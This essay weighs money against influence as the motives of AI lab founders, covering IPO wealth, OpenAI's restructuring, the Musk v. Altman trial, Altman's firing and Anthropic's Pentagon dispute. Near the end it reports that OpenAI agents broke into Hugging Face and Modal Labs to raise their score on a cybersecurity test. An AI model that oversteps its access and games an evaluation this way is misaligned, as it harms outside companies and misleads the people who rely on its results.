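The December price comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), and the figures ignore any shares the founders sold in the offering.

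OpenAI hasn't gone public, but it reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At the end of March it was valued at $852 billion, including the money it had just raised. Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it's hard to say how much AI has added to Musk's fortune. He was already the richest person in the world before he founded xAI.

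The founders' current wealth is weak evidence that they were motivated by money, because it could only have motivated them if they expected it. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg took no salary, and most investors thought their goal was silly. Hassabis had already designed successful video games, which was a safer way to get rich, and he later sold DeepMind for less than another bidder had offered. Anthropic's founders had more reason to expect money, because by 2021 they had seen OpenAI sell access to GPT-3 and take $1 billion from Microsoft. But they could hardly have expected a trillion-dollar company within six years.

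OpenAI's founders chose a structure in which nobody could own shares, but working there could still pay very well. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he told The New York Times that he had turned down offers of several times as much.

### Altman's missing shares

Altman's motives are the hardest of any founder's to explain by greed, because he runs a company worth over a trillion dollars but has no direct stake in it. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. This was still his position in October 2026, when he told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

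At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Altman's answer to the Senate had left out an indirect interest in OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice reported. According to *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial*, he held it through an investment in another entity, and Republicans on the House Oversight Committee have begun to investigate his finances.

OpenAI can also make Altman richer through its deals with companies he has invested in. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal valued his known investments at $2.8 billion or more. That May, OpenAI agreed to pay for access to posts on Reddit. Reddit's shares jumped, and Altman was one of its biggest shareholders. OpenAI said its independent directors had approved the deal.

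Still, these are roundabout ways to make money for someone who could have asked for shares. A 1% stake in OpenAI would now be worth $12.5 billion, more than four times what the Journal found. Altman has said he originally took no stake because most of the nonprofit's directors had to have no financial interest in the company. Going without shares therefore helped him keep a seat on the board. He may have given up money for the mission or for influence over it, but it's hard to argue that money was his main motive.

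### A promise and a gift

The Anthropic founders' pledge is weaker evidence about their motives than its size suggests. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders haven't decided on the amounts, timing or recipients. They also can't sell most of their shares yet, and some restrictions could last a year. The pledge is also useful to the company, which is about to raise money from the public and wants people to trust it with superintelligence.

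On the other hand, Amodei has already given away some of his shares. Lichtenberg found 4.6 million of them in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that donors can't take money back from. They were worth about $380 million at the offering price, less than 2% of what he started with. He also gave a reason for the larger pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

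Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. The fund may receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50%. The first of these rises would put the share price at about $124.50, and the price briefly reached $124.17 on December 4. Anthropic owns the fund and hasn't said when it will start giving money away.

If the founders keep their promise, it will show that they don't want $20 billion each for themselves. It won't show much about whether they want influence, because, as Sataua notes, a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how the founders vote together.

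Some employees have taken bigger financial risks relative to what they had. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Kokotajlo said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after it became public, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon also gave up millions by resigning from Anthropic, though *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) cites a report that Coxon had worked there for only a few weeks or months.

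These people show that someone inside a lab can fear AI enough to give up money over it. But they left, so their sacrifices are weak evidence about the people who stayed. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its program for donating shares, and they had pledged roughly $23 billion by the time the company went public. This suggests that many who stay aren't there only for the money. But Anthropic matches those gifts, three to one for its longest-serving staff, which makes it easier to be generous.

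### How a charity came to have shareholders

OpenAI changed its structure twice, and each change let investors earn more:

| Year | Structure | What investors could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing, because backers made donations |
| 2019 | A company with capped profits, under the nonprofit | At most 100 times their money in the first round |
| 2025 | A public benefit corporation, under the nonprofit | No limit |

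The 2019 cap was generous to investors. Someone who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. But the cap made sense for a company that expected to build AGI. If AGI earned vastly more than investors could take out, nearly all of the money would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit humanity.

OpenAI gave this up in its 2025 restructuring. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. This trade looks worse for the foundation the more successful OpenAI is. OpenAI had also planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but changed its mind in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

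The foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, at least on paper. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified at the trial that he didn't know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, as JBizNews reported in *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Musk's lawyers used this to argue that the charity was a shell. But the foundation had received its shares only two months before the end of 2025, and it has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's dangers.

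### What Brockman wrote in his diary

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of making these changes to enrich themselves, as Bloomberg reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His best evidence was Brockman's private diary. In 2017, while the founders argued over how to set up a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that making the money for themselves sounded great. But in another entry, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI complained that Musk's side had quoted the worst lines out of context.

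Brockman wasn't writing for an audience, so there's no reason to doubt that he wanted to be a billionaire, but he may also have had other motives. In the same months, Sutskever was telling the others that they needed far more computers, which donors weren't going to buy. A for-profit company would solve that problem and make Brockman rich. He didn't have to choose between helping OpenAI and getting rich, so we can't tell which he would have chosen.

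The entries also date from two years after OpenAI's founding, so they can help explain why the nonprofit didn't last but not why the founders started it.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported, but plenty of people have lawfully done things for money.

### A company's need for money

A founder can need a great deal of money without wanting any of it for himself. In 2017 Sutskever guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion, about 80 times that figure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

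If all seven founders had given Anthropic all their shares, worth about $140 billion at the offering price, the gift would have covered less than a fifth of those commitments. Even founders who kept nothing for themselves would have to raise the rest from investors or customers. Fundraising is therefore weak evidence of whether a founder is greedy, since a person who wanted to get rich and a person who wanted to cure cancer would both spend much of the year asking for billions of dollars.

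Some of the conditions attached to the money are explicit. When the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it could cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. So when OpenAI's leaders were deciding whether to keep the cap on profits, keeping it might have cost the company $20 billion.

A company is also limited by the bills it has already agreed to pay. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it would need about 25 years to bring in $800 billion. Mowshowitz says the company has $131 billion in hand and takes in more cash than it spends, so it isn't about to run out. But it signed those contracts expecting to keep growing very quickly, and to do that it has to keep building better models. A lab that stopped for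 two years to work on safety would lose customers and still owe much of the rent.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's main business plan, described in a document for investors, is to have AI build better AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Good described this feedback loop sixty years earlier.

Employees who own shares can be as demanding as investors. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Altman's removal in 2023, they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A mass departure would have made the shares nearly worthless. Many were surely loyal to Altman, or thought the board had behaved badly, but they also had a lot of money at stake.

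Companies have tried to protect themselves from this kind of pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, according to Sataua, so investors can't outvote them on those. But in Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and they are unlikely to sue directors for making too much profit. Shareholders can also sell their shares. If the price falls, the company gets less for the next shares it issues, and its employees' pay is worth less.

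A lab can probably do only as much for safety as its investors will put up with, unless it already has enough money to ignore them. Some critics go too far in concluding that every lab has to become a pure profit-maximizer or fall behind. Sutskever found investors for a company with no product, and Anthropic gave away 5% of itself just before going public.

### Are the warnings just marketing?

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, people again suspected that the labs talk about extinction because it is profitable. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) describes several ways this could work. The warnings may be advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to replace a company's accountants. They may distract people from harms that are already happening, such as privacy violations and pollution. They may persuade governments to pass rules that rich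 companies can afford to follow but new ones can't. They may also make the companies look like our saviors and help them win defense contracts, on the argument that someone worse might otherwise build the technology first. LaBossiere, a philosopher, only suspects that the warnings are a rhetorical move, and he also worries that the danger is real. Tenbarge is more confident, and calls apocalyptic talk a "tried-and-true way to build market hype".

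The advertising theory fits Anthropic's share sale badly, though it should fit best there, since the company had every reason to use whatever impresses investors. Mowshowitz read the filing and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger quite a lot, and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. In a video for investors, Amodei said the company had to manage the risks carefully, but he promised an "age of miracles". Anthropic's leaders apparently thought investors would prefer hope to fear.

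Fear may work better on donors and researchers than on shareholders. In 2015 Altman needed Musk's money, and Musk was afraid of AI. Labs have also recruited many researchers who wanted to prevent a catastrophe. A founder could therefore talk about danger to donors and researchers, then about extraordinary benefits to shareholders, and believe everything he said. Altman's public statements have changed in roughly this way as OpenAI's needs have changed, though he may also have become less worried.

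The distraction theory assumes that people have a fixed capacity for worrying about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Politicians and newspapers may behave differently, since they have limited time and space.

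The regulation theory is the most plausible of these. If a safety rule cost every company $50 million a year, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would have to close. Altman asked Congress in 2023 to require licenses for the most powerful models, which could have had this effect.

But California offered a good test the next year, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies and left small ones alone. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The industry as a whole doesn't seem to secretly want regulation. The leading labs also don't seem to need a law to keep out small companies that can't afford $800 billion of computing power.

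Models that anyone can download for free are a more serious threat to the labs' profits, and a strict safety law could ban such models. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for a ban. He had an interest of his own, because Meta was giving its models away.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false" and points out that people with no company to promote are also worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. He says most were academics with no ties to a company. More than half of the respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

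The results depend somewhat on the question's wording. In a similar survey from 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. Worried people may also be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. Even so, if only companies promoted this fear, the bias would have to be enormous for about half of the respondents to share it.

Alexander's other examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton has put the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%. Alexander says neither had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years. He quit in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which is the opposite of what someone running a marketing campaign would do. The third winner, LeCun, says he isn't worried,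 though he now runs a $3 billion AI company. If money explained opinions about extinction, he should be giving warnings too.

Alexander also argues that the labs' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This is roughly true of Musk and Altman, which is enough to refute the idea that they invented the danger to sell a product. "Exact same" is too strong for the others. Amodei discussed the risk in 2013, but mostly to tell Yudkowsky that he was exaggerating it. There's little dated evidence of what Hassabis thought before DeepMind.

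Alexander makes a good case that the fear is real, but a founder can fear superintelligence and also want to get rich from it. Brockman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk six years after wondering how to make a billion dollars, and he was presumably sincere both times. The surveyed academics' sincerity is also weak evidence about founders' motives, because the academics were giving their views on the danger, and very few of them have raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence.

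Money can also affect what people sincerely believe. LaBossiere suggests that AI leaders may have persuaded themselves, falsely, that AI will kill us. A more likely false belief is that they are the right people to build it. Anthropic's founders argued in 2023 that careful developers should be at the frontier, when believing this was already profitable. Acting on this belief has since made each of them about $20 billion, and any founder who came to doubt it now would have to tell thousands of employees and everyone who bought shares in November.

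## How much does the wish for influence explain?

Money and influence are easiest to tell apart as motives when a founder can get more of one by giving up some of the other. Several founders have faced that choice, usually while fighting over who would control a lab or what people could do with its AI. Emails or sworn testimony record many of these fights.

### DeepMind tries to leave Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their company in January 2014, they took less money from Google than Facebook was offering. In return they got Google's computers, a ban on military use, and a safety board with outside members. They would have sold to Facebook if they had only wanted to be rich. A wish for control alone would have made them reluctant to sell at all, but DeepMind was short of cash, and staying independent would have been little use if it couldn't pay for its experiments. Through the conditions,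 the founders tried to keep some say over the technology after giving up ownership of it.

The safeguards turned out to be weak, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for stronger ones. They reportedly argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, a board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

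DeepMind was in a poor position to bargain. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion that year. Hassabis could have resigned, but he would have left the computers and most of his colleagues behind.

Greed is a poor explanation for this episode, since moving a company into a nonprofit structure doesn't make anyone rich. But it's hard to say which kind of influence the founders wanted. Independence would have prevented a single corporation from controlling AGI, and it would also have given Hassabis and his colleagues more power over their own work. Either a concern for safety or a dislike of having a boss could explain the proposal.

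Hassabis eventually gained influence by staying. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put him in charge of both. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". His successor reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

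It's surprising that a man who has worked toward AGI all his life would hand over daily control just when he thinks it is near. If he did so freely, he probably cares less about being in command than most founders do. But we don't know how much choice he had, and his unit was struggling at the time. Axios reported that its next big model was months behind, several top researchers had left for competitors, and employees were unhappy.

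### Who would control OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders argued about power much more openly, and in writing. On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk told the others it was time for OpenAI's next step. The founders had already agreed they needed a for-profit company, and they spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would own and run it. OpenAI later published many of the messages in its own defense, and it chose which ones to release.

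Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the shares. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. OpenAI says he told the others on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If that is accurate, he wanted the money mostly to pay for another enormous project.

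In mid-September Musk proposed a board of seven. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 people, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His four seats would be 57% of the initial board, 33% of a board of 12 and 25% of a board of 16. He called 25% influence his minimum comfort level.

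But under the rules, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a new one. Two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept his majority, for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote in the same email that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things.

The two sides still disagreed about Musk's intentions nine years later. Musk testified that his control would have faded as investors joined, and compared this to Tesla, where he once held a majority and now has about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman testified that Musk had refused to sign a contract promising to give up control. He also said that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should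 pass it to my children", as Bloomberg reported. Musk's email supports both accounts, because in it he predicts that his control will shrink but gives himself the power to prevent that.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. On September 20 they changed their minds and emailed him and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job.

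Musk had argued that the others would always have the power to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so their leaving wouldn't stop him. This argument makes sense only if the people who build the first AGI will have extraordinary power. Because they believed a small group could gain that power, an ordinary dispute over shares and titles became a dispute over who might rule the world.

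They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman had reportedly considered running for governor of California that year. Still, they credited him with holding firm on the question of control when they had been ready to ignore it.

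They then admitted that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions, and that they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they thought their shares were good enough. This is some of the best evidence about motives from any of the labs, because the two men were writing privately and the admission made them look bad. Money had nearly persuaded them to accept an arrangement that they believed could lead to a dictatorship. They now offered to give up their shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would keep Musk as a partner.

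Musk answered within minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI has since said that the talks ended when it refused to give Musk full control, but Musk was the one who declared them over.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed moving it into Tesla, which would have put it under his control. The others refused. Brockman replied, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said they weren't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He probably believed in the mission, but he had also noticed how useful it was, and called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

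Musk resigned the next month. Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, not because of a dispute over principles. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman cited as evidence an email in which Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind without drastic changes. But Musk sent that email in December 2018, ten months after he resigned. His January 2018 message is better evidence, though it fits a loss of confidence and a wish for control equally well.

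According to OpenAI, it offered Musk shares several times after setting up its for-profit arm in 2019, and he turned them down. Shares without control apparently didn't interest him. He was already very rich, so refusing them was a smaller sacrifice than it would be for most people, but someone mainly after money would have taken them. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. His objection to giving one person control may have been sincere, but it also made it easier for him to lead the company.

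### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI's safeguard against a dictator was its nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive. In June 2023, five months before the board fired him, Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust any one person with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him.

Sutskever had wanted Altman removed for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left in 2023, he discussed Altman with three who remained, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At their request he wrote a 52-page memo, which he sent as a disappearing email. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

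According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever's memo accused Altman of setting his executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, and he didn't check it with the other people involved. He said he has since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

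Former directors testified that they removed Altman because they doubted his honesty and candor and because he resisted their oversight. A law firm hired by the next board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety or the speed of development. So the firing wasn't simply a cautious faction overthrowing a reckless boss. Still, the directors' main job was to supervise someone who might build AGI, and they couldn't do this if they didn't believe what he told them.

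Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and blamed misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but little other power. Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees not to feel strongly about the firing, but hundreds threatened to leave. At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. She had a point, because an organization that exists to protect humanity should sometimes be willing to close. But she would have had to show that this was one of those times, and the board had barely explained its decision to the staff.

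That weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Dario Amodei would then have led two of the world's most advanced labs. Sutskever said he didn't know which side had suggested the merger, but he was very unhappy about it. Asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the proposal and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

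He then signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He testified that he wasn't worried at the time about losing his shares. His lawyer wouldn't let him say how much they were worth.

Altman also had a choice, because Microsoft had offered him and Brockman their own new AI lab with plenty of money and computers. He instead returned to OpenAI, where he had no direct stake and had to give up his board seat until the following March. This looks more like a desire for influence than for wealth, but he may simply have been attached to something he had helped build. Quartz reported that he told the jury he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed".

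### Can people trust Altman with it?

The New Yorker returned to this question in April 2026 with "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined the products Altman is building and how he sells them to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). Semafor reported that people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to run OpenAI and to lead such a powerful technology.

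Paul Graham, an admirer who chose Altman to run Y Combinator, told the same magazine in 2016 that Altman was "extremely good at becoming powerful". People can be good at gaining power without wanting it for its own sake. But this skill helps explain why colleagues who thought Altman was dishonest also thought his dishonesty mattered so much.

Altman answered the article a few days later, in a blog post he wrote after someone threw a firebomb at his house. He said he wasn't proud of avoiding conflict, or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board. He thought the idea of being the one who controls AGI had made people in the industry do crazy things, and compared it to the ring of power in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. He had proposed something similar to Musk in 2015, when he also suggested that five people should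 decide the hard cases.

### Anthropic's trust

Amodei has fought for power too. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei, before leaving OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever was on the other side of this dispute, which he listed as "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Sutskever said he didn't know the exact conditions but had the impression they weren't fair. If the memo is right, Amodei left partly because he couldn't get the authority he wanted. He might have wanted that authority so he could make OpenAI safer, since he thought its leaders were careless, and he might also have wanted to be in charge.

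He and the other founders gave away some power at their own company. In September 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust would elect one director at first and a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. One of the first was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had found it very improbable that nine people would take over the world with AI.

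Founders who only wanted to get rich would have had little reason to create Anthropic's trust, because investors usually pay more for shares in a company they can influence. Founders who wanted influence for its own sake would have had even less. The trust is therefore some of the best evidence that Anthropic's founders wanted power partly as a means to other ends. It also had the practical benefits of reassuring safety-minded recruits and distinguishing Anthropic from OpenAI.

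But the founders kept a good deal of control. They hold a narrow majority of the votes on most shareholder questions, and the 2023 design lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. We also don't know what would happen if the trust's directors tried to fire Amodei. OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but the dismissal didn't last because the staff and the investors wanted him back.

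In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He thought there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading them. His modest account leaves out how hard some of those leaders fought for the job.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Fortune published that story on February 24, 2026. The next day it reported that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had given Anthropic until Friday to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions or lose $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

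Anthropic didn't give in. Before the deadline, the Pentagon called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Afterwards, it named his company a "supply chain risk", a label that discourages military contractors from using its products. Fortune reported that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Altman said that deal included similar limits.

The lawsuits have had different outcomes because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm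 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the dispute in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The $200 million was a small sacrifice, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, because nobody knew in February how many customers it would scare away. The dispute made Anthropic popular with many people, and its app went to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. Refusing may have been good for business, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when a government was threatening it.

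This is the clearest case of a founder using influence to limit what people do with the technology. It also involved a private company telling an elected government what it may not do, and the Pentagon's complaint wasn't absurd. The appeals court's majority accepted its argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Someone uncomfortable with concentrated power could reasonably dislike both of Amodei's options, because agreeing to every use would have given more power to whoever runs the military, and refusing kept some of that power for himself.

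Anthropic was able to refuse because it still owned its models. DeepMind's founders asked for a similar limit in 2014 and got a contract, but they couldn't enforce it once Google owned the company, and several militaries now use its technology. A founder who wants to set safety conditions therefore also has a good reason to want control, which makes the two motives even harder to separate.

### Money and influence compared

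The table shows what each motive predicts.

| Episode | A founder seeking wealth would | A founder seeking influence would | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale, 2014 | Accept Facebook's higher offer | Sell only with a say over the technology | Its founders chose Google and set conditions |
| DeepMind's talks, ending in 2021 | Stay with Google | Ask for independence | They asked, and Alphabet refused |
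| OpenAI's talks, 2017 (Musk) | Take a large stake under any leader | Insist on control | He insisted, left, and later turned down shares |
| OpenAI's talks, 2017 (Sutskever and Brockman) | Accept Musk's terms | Object to his control | They nearly accepted, then objected |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Take the best-paid job | Get OpenAI back | He went back without a direct stake |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Leave control with shareholders | Keep the right to choose directors | Its founders gave away part of that right |
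| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Accept the terms | Keep a veto, or accept and stay close to the government | Anthropic kept its veto |

Influence predicts these choices better than money does. The main exception is that Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, which they said was partly because of money. But the comparison is slightly biased against money as an explanation, because most of these people were already rich or could easily become so, and they needed another fortune less than they needed a say in what happened. It also covers only famous fights over control, where we would expect people who care about control to show it, so a founder who quietly took the higher salary wouldn't appear in the table.

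In several rows, the wish for influence and the wish for money favor the same choice over a longer period. Control of OpenAI in 2017 would have made Musk far richer if the company succeeded, whatever he wanted the money for. Altman's return kept him at the head of a company whose deals could benefit his other investments. Anthropic's founders now have both the voting power and about $20 billion each.

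It's harder still to tell whether founders want influence as a means or for its own sake. The best test is whether they hand power to someone more careful when they get the chance, and few have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial example, although no crisis has tested it. In 2023 Sutskever thought Altman was unfit to build AGI, but when he had the chance, he didn't support giving OpenAI to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over how it was run. He may have had good reasons to distrust Anthropic too, but he didn't give any.

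Sutskever testified that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone like a saint to get the job. If he's right, the average founder's motives matter less, because founders who don't care much about power will tend to lose it to those who do.

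Musk, Amodei and Sutskever each left OpenAI after losing a dispute over who should run it or how, and each then founded a lab where he had more control.

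## Why do the labs keep building while their leaders call for a slower pace?

In the second half of 2026, several of the people who had fought for control of the labs began saying that AI was improving too fast, but they kept building it. A lab that slowed down would lose money and its place in the race, so the leaders' actions that year are better evidence of their motives than most of their earlier statements.

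### What they asked for

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Nearly a quarter of them were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including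 Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't say it was necessary yet, and signing didn't commit anyone to slowing down. On September 4, a group of state lawmakers went further in a letter, calling on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

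Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days later. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he could say that he no longer gained anything by making the company sound powerful.

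Fortune reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly replied, "Jacob is correct here." His reply is more puzzling than the resignation because he agreed about the danger but stayed. Fortune attributes the labs' rush to build superintelligence first to the "better us" argument, which may also explain why he stayed.

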